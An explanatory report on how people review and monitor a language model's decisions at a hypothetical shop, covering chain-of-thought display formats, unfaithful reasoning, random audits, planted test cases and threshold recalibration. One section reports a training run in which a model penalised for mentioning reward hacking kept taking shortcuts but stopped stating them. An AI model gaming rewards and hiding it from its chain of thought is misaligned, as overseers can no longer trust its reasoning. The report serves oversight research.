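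These percentages are based on small counts. People appear to have located 21 of 22 errors in the plain text and 12 of 21 in plan-and-solve, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the false alarms were probably 2 of 26 and 5 of 26, which is weak evidence of any difference.

The task was also easier than a real review. Each participant saw the same problem in all six formats, some with a planted error and some without, so they could compare the versions. The solutions averaged fewer than four steps. Every planted error was a wrong calculation or a false premise, and none was an omission. Lim and colleagues also used only problems that GPT-5 had originally answered correctly in all six formats, so the experiment didn't test whether finding a faulty step helps people reject a wrong answer.

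Participants often disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If the shop told its reviewers to "check the key step", they might check different steps.

*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) presents a chain-of-thought format designed for checking. Each step gives its goal, premises and result, with enough context for a reader to check it separately. Readers can click on a step to highlight the earlier ones it depends on. If they find a mistake, they can write a correction, and the model continues from there.

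In the trial, 80 people judged four solutions to arithmetic word problems, two right and two wrong. Schröppel randomly gave some of them the new format and the rest an ordinary chain of thought.

| | New format (37 people) | Ordinary chain of thought (43 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Answers judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| People who recognised at least one wrong answer | 13 (35%) | 24 (56%) |

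People found the new format significantly easier and more useful, but they didn't judge answers more accurately with it. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy is roughly −17 to +5 percentage points, so the new format could help slightly or do considerable harm. Its chains were about three times as long, which Schröppel suggests may have offset the benefits. If the shop chose the review screen its staff rated most useful, they could catch fewer errors.

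### Raw chains are hard to read

Models trained to reason at length produce much messier text than the text in these formats. They may try an approach, abandon it, and return to it later. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked 100 people to rate reasoning about overlapping periods in people's careers. Each group of 25 saw one type of text: DeepSeek R1's raw chains of thought, summaries of those chains in fewer than 100 words, post-hoc explanations, or short, correct chains written by a program.

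Raw chains got the worst ratings. On the statement "I could follow each step in the reasoning without confusion", they scored 3.46 out of 5, compared with 4.54 for the summaries and 4.84 for the program's chains. On mental demand, where higher is worse, the raw chains scored 4.65 and the summaries 2.87.

A smooth summary can seem more complete than the reasoning it came from. People agreed more strongly that there were "no major gaps or missing reasoning steps" in the summaries (4.54) than in the raw chains (3.33). But a second model had made the summaries by shortening those chains, so the summaries probably left out more. Together with Park and colleagues' results on omissions, this suggests that reviewers will rarely notice when a summary has dropped an important assumption, like the one about the kettle's shipping.

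The study collected ratings and didn't test whether people found errors. But fatigue matters for someone who does 72 reviews a day, so the shop can't assume its reviewers will read every word of a chain of thought. It could show them the summary suggested in the previous section, which has to list every assumption, with the full text one click away.

### Software that marks suspect steps

Another approach is to keep the full text and use software to point out the steps that need checking. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, built a tool called ReasonDiag that does this in five stages:

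1. It splits the chain of thought into sentences and uses a language model to pick out those that make a checkable claim.
2. It links each claim to the earlier claims it depends on.
3. It searches the web for evidence for and against factual claims.
4. It translates each inference into formal logic and uses a separate program to test whether the conclusion follows from its premises.
5. It marks the suspect steps in red and shows which later steps depend on them.

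The logic test could catch some of the omissions that people miss, because a conclusion that needs an unstated assumption doesn't follow from the stated premises. For example, "The kettle left the warehouse on 1 May" doesn't imply that it arrived by any particular date. But ordinary reasoning often leaves out obvious steps, so the test also flags many sound steps.

Chen and colleagues tested ReasonDiag on 13 chains that contained 2,030 sentences. On average, it flagged 80% of the faulty sentences, but only 31% of its flags were correct. GPT-5, simply prompted to look for errors, found 66% of the faulty sentences, and 43% of its flags were correct. When ReasonDiag wrongly flagged one step, it often wrongly flagged later steps that depended on it, and these later flags made up 44% of its false alarms.

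No one yet knows whether the marks help people. Sixteen participants tried the tool on two examples and gave it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps. But the study had no comparison group and didn't report how many errors people found with and without the tool. Lim and colleagues' results and Schröppel's are good reasons not to rely on these ratings. The marks could even do harm if reviewers stopped reading the unmarked steps, which would still contain about a fifth of the errors.

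The shop would probably gain little from such a tool. The chain of thought about the kettle is only five sentences long, so a reviewer can read it faster than they can investigate several false alarms. Marking makes more sense for long chains, such as those in the ReasonDiag test, which had 28 to 154 checkable sentences. Few reviewers could check that many in five minutes.

### When a faulty step leads to a right answer

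A reviewer who finds every faulty step still has to decide what to do about the answer, because long chains of thought often contain mistakes that the model later corrects. In one of the ReasonDiag examples, a 97-step calculation, the model repeatedly reached an impossible result, such as a single digit equal to 10, and went back to change earlier digits. The people who labelled the test data counted mistakes as errors even if the model later corrected them, so a step correctly marked as an error may no longer affect the answer.

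A model can also answer correctly after a chain of thought that supports a different answer. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained small models on questions paired with correct answers and deliberately wrong chains of thought. One trained model was asked where else a man worked while he was employed at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. In its chain of thought, it cited his job at a British air force college in 1959, but it then correctly answered "History Museum of Armenia".

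Training on wrong chains did not consistently reduce the models' accuracy. Bhambri and colleagues also report that correct chains led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems. These models had only one or two billion parameters, and in the experiments with wrong chains, training rewarded a mismatch between the chain and the answer. The results show that a model can get the chain right and the answer wrong, or the reverse, but not how often this happens in a large commercial model.

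Treating every faulty step as a wrong answer could leave the shop with many more errors. Suppose that 90% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones have a chain of thought with a faulty step. At a threshold of 0.85, the queue would contain 612 wrong answers and 264 right ones with a faulty step. Reviewers who found every faulty step and overturned the answer each time would leave 332 errors, made up of the 264 right answers they overturned and 68 wrong answers without a faulty step. The shop's usual reviewers leave 202.

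Reviewers would do better to rework the answer from the order record when they find a faulty step. For the blanket, they would correct 13 days to 23, check the new figure against the 30-day window, and confirm the approval. If they reworked the answer correctly in all 876 cases, only the 68 errors would remain.

### Reasoning that leaves out the real cause

Every step in a chain of thought can be reasonable while the text still leaves out something that changed the answer. Researchers need experiments to find such omissions. One method is to add a hint to a question, pick the cases where the hint changes the model's answer, and count how often the chain of thought mentions the hint. Another is to alter or remove a step and see whether the answer changes. If it never does, the model probably didn't depend on that step.

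*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study by Young of 12 models with downloadable weights, in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method predicted faithfulness better than model size did, so the shop can't assume that a larger model's chain of thought will reflect its reasoning more accurately. The same paper cites evidence that training a model only on whether its final answers are correct reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points while accuracy stayed the same.

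It also describes an experiment that corrupted individual steps to see how this affected the answer. Corruptions stopped having an effect about 70% to 85% of the way through the chain, which suggests that the answer was already fixed by then. If so, the last steps may be closer to a post-hoc explanation, and a reviewer looking for the cause of a wrong answer might do better to start near the beginning.

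Training can also teach a model to stop mentioning what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that penalised signs of reward hacking (getting a good grade through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly). The penalty also affected what the model wrote in its chain of thought.

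Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent during the run, but features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a similar run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. This evidence comes from one small run and one comparison, so the effect could be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

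The shop could make the same mistake when it retrains its model on reviewers' decisions. Suppose reviewers mark "I'll assume standard shipping" as a fault, and the shop penalises the model for writing it. The model might learn to check the shipping method, or it might keep making the assumption without stating it. That would replace a visible assumption with an omission, which reviewers are much worse at finding. It would be safer to train the model on the corrected answers and leave the wording of its reasoning alone.

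### What an unfaithful chain is still good for

A reviewer judging a single decision can use a checkable claim even if the chain of thought is unfaithful, as the previous section explained. Such claims are common. In Chen and colleagues' test, 1,171 of the 2,030 sentences (58%) contained one.

Checking these claims helps less if the chain of thought draws the reviewer's attention to the wrong issue. In the lamp example, the chain of thought discusses the scratch, so the reviewer may examine the photograph carefully but never check whether a colleague agreed to the refund. To find that problem, they would have to read the customer's message as well as the chain of thought. Reading the message first may help, because the reviewer would then know what the chain of thought left out.

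The shop's managers could also wrongly conclude from the lamp case that the model was too lenient about scratches. They might then rewrite that part of the instructions while customers kept getting refunds by claiming that someone had already agreed. Some of those approvals would score above the threshold, so no reviewer would see them. The shop would learn more by removing the claim from a sample of messages and comparing the answers than by reading more chains of thought.

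### Which providers show the raw reasoning

What reviewers can check also depends on what the model's provider supplies. Chen and colleagues listed the policies of seven providers as of March 2026. In the table, "API" means the connection that lets another company's software use the model. The shop would use this connection to build its review screen.

| Provider | Through the API | In the provider's own app |
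|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summary | Summary |
| Google | Summary | Summary |
| Anthropic | Raw reasoning | Summary |
| xAI | None | Summary |
| DeepSeek | Raw reasoning | Raw reasoning |
| Qwen | Raw reasoning | Raw reasoning |
| Mistral | Raw reasoning | Raw reasoning |

The entry for Anthropic's API may be wrong. It uses Claude Opus 4 as its example, but according to Anthropic's documentation for the Claude 4 models, developers received a summary of the reasoning. Providers can also change what they show when they release a new model, so the shop should check the current documentation before designing a screen around raw reasoning.

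A summary can hide uncertainty as well as missing steps. In another ReasonDiag example, DeepSeek R1's chain of thought gave a baseball player's statistics, followed by "but I'm not sure". It later repeated the figures as fact without new evidence. A reader of the full text could notice the change, but a summary based on the later steps would contain only the confident version.

If the shop can get only summaries, it could ask the model to include in its answer a list of every fact it assumed. The model would write this list after its reasoning, so the list might be incomplete or unfaithful, like any post-hoc explanation. But a reviewer could check each item against the order record.

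## Checking the system once it is running

Suppose the shop stops accepting returns of opened headphones in July, but nobody updates the model's instructions. The model keeps approving these refunds with confidence scores around 0.97, and errors among released outputs double from 220 a day to 440. The review queue still holds 2,000 outputs, 680 of them wrong, and reviewers still change about 610, so all the figures the shop gets from its reviewers look the same as they did in June.

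### The missing labels

Reviewers label only escalated outputs, so the shop learns about errors in released outputs only if someone complains. Customers complain when they are wrongly refused a refund, but few will report one they shouldn't have received.

This is known as the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a decision system come from the same system people are trying to improve. The labelled cases can therefore be very different from the rest. In the shop's queue, 66% of the model's answers are right, compared with 91% overall. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports a similar gap for an automatic checker that flags unsupported claims. In one condition, 67% of its flags were right in a sample of hard cases, compared with 96% (23 of 24) in a representative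 sample.

Missing labels also bias any attempt to update the threshold. If the shop repeats its cost sweep on reviewed cases, it can work out what would happen at 0.70 but not at 0.95, because it has no labels above 0.85. The sweep can therefore support lowering the threshold but never raising it. Suppose accuracy in the 0.85 to 0.95 band fell from 92% to 75%. Reviewing those cases would now be worthwhile, because the break-even point is 82%, but the cases already being reviewed would not show the drop.

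Lowering the threshold by mistake is also hard to undo. If the shop lowers it to 0.70 after a lucky run of right answers, it stops getting the labels that would reveal the mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using deliberately low estimates of accuracy.

Statistical corrections won't make up for the missing labels. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains that standard adjustments for biased samples often fail on this problem. They typically give more weight to labelled cases that resemble the unlabelled ones. At the shop, no labelled case has a score above 0.85, so the adjustments have no cases in that range to reweight.

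### A random audit of released outputs

The remedy is to grade a random sample of released outputs. If the shop audits 200 a day at a threshold of 0.85, the daily sample will contain 5.5 errors on average, or 11 if the error rate doubles.

Chance can easily hide the difference on a single day. In the table, the alarm goes off at the lowest error count that a system with the normal error rate would reach less than 5% of the time.

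| Days of audits | Errors expected at the normal rate | Errors expected at double the rate | Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 11 | 11 | 2% | 54% |
| 2 | 11 | 22 | 18 | 3% | 84% |
| 3 | 16.5 | 33 | 24 | 5% | 96% |

The audits detect most doublings within two days and nearly all within three. They cost $600 a day at $3 each, while an undetected doubling costs $6,600 a day.

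Counting errors separately by score band helps. The top band normally contributes about 1.5 errors to a day's audit, but the headphone mistakes would raise that to 7. An alarm set at five errors in that band would have an 83% chance of going off on the first day. But each extra count adds another chance of a false alarm, so the shop should keep the number of groups small.

Ordinary reviewers would flag many right answers by mistake, as they would when grading a sample before launch. They would flag about 14 outputs on a normal day and 18 if the error rate doubled. If experienced staff rechecked every flagged output, the counts would be 4.4 and 8.8, which are much easier to tell apart.

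Farran (2026) warns in *When Your Model Stops Working* that a daily test at the usual 5% level will almost certainly raise false alarms within a year. If the shop checked every three days, it could expect five or six false alarms a year. Grading a fresh sample of 600 before acting on an alarm would reduce that to about one every four years and still detect 92% of doublings.

Farran's alternative limits the chance of a false alarm, however long the checks continue. The shop starts with an imaginary stake of $1, doubles it for each wrong output in the audit and multiplies it by 0.972 for each right one. While the error rate stays at 2.75%, the stake's expected value never grows, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 and raises a false alarm is at most one in 20. If the error rate doubles, the stake reaches $20 after about 300 outputs, or a day and a half.

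A bet started at launch would have shrunk to almost nothing by the time a later change occurred. Farran therefore starts a new bet with every observation and divides the original dollar among them, with smaller shares for later bets. If the shop started one bet a day, it would detect a doubling on day 100 about six days later. That is slower than the three-day check, but the chance of a false alarm over the system's life would be at most 5%. Farran's monitor uses the method to check the calibration of numerical forecasts. The shop's version needs a reliable figure for the normal error rate.

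A language model could grade more outputs to speed up detection. In tests on question answering, *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combined a few human labels with many from a model, which shortened the average time to an alarm and kept false alarms below the chosen limit. The shop would still need the human labels, because a grading model that hadn't been given the headphone rule would make the same mistake as the model it was grading.

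The audit requires about three more reviewers. Lykouris and Weng argue against reserving a fixed share of reviewers for labelling, because it wastes capacity when the workload fluctuates. Their system instead sends some posts for review only to get a label, never more than one at a time, and gives them priority. It chooses the posts whose labels would be most informative, so those labels alone wouldn't give a fair estimate of the overall error rate.

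### Why approval rates and review times are not enough

The shop also needs to know whether its reviewers are still catching errors. It already records how often they approve the model's answers and how long they take, but neither figure measures this.

The usual reviewers approve 69.5% of the queue and leave 202 errors in it. Someone who approved the same share at random, without reading anything, would leave about 875 errors, more than the 680 that were there before review, so the approval rate alone can't show whether reviewers are catching errors.

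Review time is just as ambiguous. Reviewers may speed up because they have stopped checking or because they have become more skilled. The English mammogram readers got faster over a session without finding fewer cancers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for combinations, such as review times that fall while approval stays constant, or that don't rise when cases become more complex. These patterns are good reasons to investigate but don't prove that anything is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may adapt to whatever the organisation measures. Reviewers who knew the shop timed them could leave each case open longer.

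### Planted cases

A planted case is one whose correct answer the operator already knows. Cases where the model's output is wrong measure the reviewers' catch rate, and cases where it is right measure their false-overturn rate. The set needs both kinds, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

To measure a catch rate of 80% to within five percentage points, the shop needs about 250 planted wrong answers. If each of its 28 reviewers gets one a day, that takes nine working days. A single reviewer would see only about 20 in a month, which gives a margin of 18 points, so monthly results are too imprecise to rank staff. If a planted error takes 15 minutes to prepare and five to review, it costs $12 at the reviewers' wage, or $336 a day for the team. Planted right answers cost less because the shop can reuse real cases that experienced staff have already settled.

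People behave differently when they know that a case is a test. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1977 study in which laboratories produced more false positives and more false negatives on disguised samples than on declared ones. Hundl and Neuman's own laboratory, in Houston, disguises its test cases. A separate quality team invents the people involved, obtains real case numbers from the police and copies the usual packaging and wording. For fingerprint tests, staff volunteers have their prints in the local database under false names. Between 2015 and 2018, the team submitted 973 cases. Analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests.

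Airports have had more trouble making their tests realistic. Their software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, and screeners who miss too many must retrain. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images. About 34% contained a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 8% for weapons inserted into bags and 65% for those placed among loose items in a tray.

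Unrealistic test cases make reviewers look better than they are. If the shop's reviewers recognised 34% of planted errors as tests and caught all of those, a true catch rate of 80% would appear to be 87%. The best test cases are real mistakes from the audit, with new names, dates and order numbers. The order records have to match these new details, and the software must stop the reviewer's decision from triggering a real refund.

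Some planted errors are unusable. *EduPanel* altered 34 of its system's ratings but later discarded eight because the experts did not clearly agree or the error could not be verified from the video alone. The shop should have two experienced people answer each planted case independently before using it.

The mix of planted errors also matters. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. Together the reviewers caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. Litvak notes that nobody knows how closely the planted errors match those in real papers. If the shop planted only wrong dates and amounts, it could overestimate how many unstated assumptions its reviewers catch.

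Reviewers should know that planted cases exist, but not which ones they are. When a reviewer misses one, Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, a change of task or retraining.

### Blind second reviews

The shop can also estimate the catch rate from real cases. It sends a random tenth of reviewed cases to a second person, who doesn't see the first decision. An experienced colleague settles any disagreement. The Houston laboratory does something similar with firearms. Its second examiners normally see the first examiner's notes and conclusions, but in a blind verification the laboratory hides them.

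At the shop's usual rates, two independent reviewers would disagree on about 17% of the queue. The method tends to overestimate the catch rate because it leaves out errors that both reviewers miss. If they miss errors independently, a true rate of 80% looks like 83%. If the second reviewer misses half of the errors the first one missed, it looks like 89%. Planted cases don't have this problem, but they may be unrealistic, so it makes sense to use both methods.

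### A randomised test of the review screen

The shop's own test of the chain of thought could also include two-sided arguments. For each escalated case, the software randomly chooses one of three screens:

- the model's answer alone
- the answer and the chain of thought
- the answer and a second model's arguments for and against it

All three screens show the same order record and policy. The model and threshold must stay fixed during the test.

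Palod and colleagues gave each participant only one kind of display, so differences between people added noise to the comparison. Assigning screens case by case avoids this, because every reviewer uses all three. But reviewers may carry over what they learn from one screen to the next. A reviewer who reads in one chain of thought that the model assumes standard shipping may look for the same assumption when the next screen shows only an answer. This would make the screens seem more alike than they are. If the shop suspects this, it could assign each reviewer one screen for a whole day, but the test would have to run longer.

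The main outcomes are the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that reviewers accept. The shop should also record the time per case and whether the results change over a shift. Experienced staff need to establish the right answers without knowing which screen the reviewer saw. An automatic grader would be risky, even if its overall accuracy were high. The checker in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* agreed with the main rater, itself a language model, on 92% of cases, but its false-positive rate ranged from 3% to 33% across conditions. Differences like that could create an apparent effect where there was none.

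Palod and colleagues' participants accepted about 54% of wrong answers when they saw the answer alone and 47% when they saw two-sided arguments. The number of wrong answers needed per screen to detect such a fall, with an 80% chance of success and a 5% significance level, is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.54 × 0.46 + 0.47 × 0.53) / (0.54 − 0.47)² ≈ 800

Palod and colleagues had about 100 per display. For three screens, the shop needs 2,400 wrong answers, or about 7,000 escalations, which takes three and a half days. Correcting for the three comparisons between screens raises the total to about 9,400 escalations, or just under five days. Grading those escalations at $3 each costs about $28,000.

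The shop's reviewers accept only 20% of wrong answers, so the effect may be smaller. If acceptance fell by the same proportion, from 20% to 17.4%, detecting the drop would take about 3,500 wrong answers per screen and 16 days, even without the correction. Testing whether a screen's effect changes between the first and second half of a shift would take about four times as many cases as testing the effect itself.

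Detecting a difference between screens isn't enough to choose the best one. If reviewers accepted 13% of wrong answers instead of 20%, they would correct 48 more errors a day, saving about $1,430. Either a 3.6-percentage-point rise in the false-overturn rate or an extra 72 seconds per review would cancel that saving.

### When to set a new threshold

Some changes should lead the shop to recheck the threshold immediately, without waiting for the audit to detect a problem.

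| Change | What the shop should do |
|---|---|
| New model version | Test the new version on stored requests and choose a new threshold |
| Changed prompt | Do the same, even if the new wording seems equivalent |
| Changed inputs, such as a new type of product | Grade a fresh sample that includes them |
| Changed returns policy | Correct the stored answers, then test again |
| New reviewers | Measure the catch rate and false-overturn rate again |

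New reviewers affect the escalation threshold only if it is based on costs or on errors after review. A threshold that limits errors among outputs released without review doesn't depend on who the reviewers are.

Changing the model can change which outputs pass a fixed cut-off. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of several models score the same machine-learning proposals. On the main set, GPT-5.5 scored 0.73 standard deviations lower than GPT-5.4. With the same cut-off, the two versions gave different pass-or-fail results for 33% of the proposals. Rescaling the new scores reduced this to 19%. A trial on 48 proposals had suggested a smaller shift of 0.45 standard deviations, so a small test can detect a change but give an inaccurate estimate of its size.

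Newer versions weren't always stricter. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, and Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Mistral still wrote a specific justification for each one, so someone reading only the justifications wouldn't have noticed the repeated scores. These scores measured quality rather than confidence in an answer, but an organisation that gets its confidence scores from a judge model could have the same problem.

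Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 model calls before a new version goes live. If most scores are identical, the organisation shouldn't use the new version. If the order of the cases has changed more than it does between two runs of the same version, the organisation should score the cases again or keep the old version. If the scores have shifted as a whole but the order is intact, the organisation can recalibrate.

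A new prompt can also make an old threshold unreliable. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, found that recalibration could restore their method's error guarantees after the prompt changed. When they changed the mix of questions, a single threshold exceeded the error limit in up to 47% of trials.

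Less visible changes can also cause drift. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the search system, software tools and refusal rules among the possible sources. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed test set after any change of provider, version, numerical precision or text-generation settings, and going back to the old configuration if reliability falls.

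The shop's test set should contain requests and their correct decisions, not graded model outputs. A new version may answer differently, which would make the old grades useless, but software can compare its answers with the correct decisions, so no one has to grade them. The shop can then choose a threshold as it did before launch, while the old version keeps running. It should regularly replace some of the stored requests with recent ones from the audit, since a set from June would contain no requests about opened headphones decided under the July rule.

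### Signs of failure

| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| The model makes confident mistakes | Errors rise in the audit while the queue looks normal |
| The score no longer separates right answers from wrong ones | The share of wrong answers falls in the queue and rises in the audit (both would be 9% with random scores) |
| All the scores move up or down | The escalation rate jumps although the requests haven't changed |
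| The score collapses or goes missing | A large share of outputs have the same score |
| The model fails on one kind of request | The overall audit result is steady, but errors cluster in one category |
| Reviewers approve out of habit | They miss more planted errors and change fewer answers |
| Reviewers become too suspicious | They overturn more planted right answers |
| Reviewers have too little time | The backlog grows, reviews get shorter and the catch rate falls |
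| Reviewers recognise planted cases | Their catch rate is much higher on planted cases than in blind second reviews |
| The screen persuades without informing | Reviewers accept more right answers and more wrong ones |
| Auditors are too lenient | Experienced staff find errors in outputs that the auditors passed |
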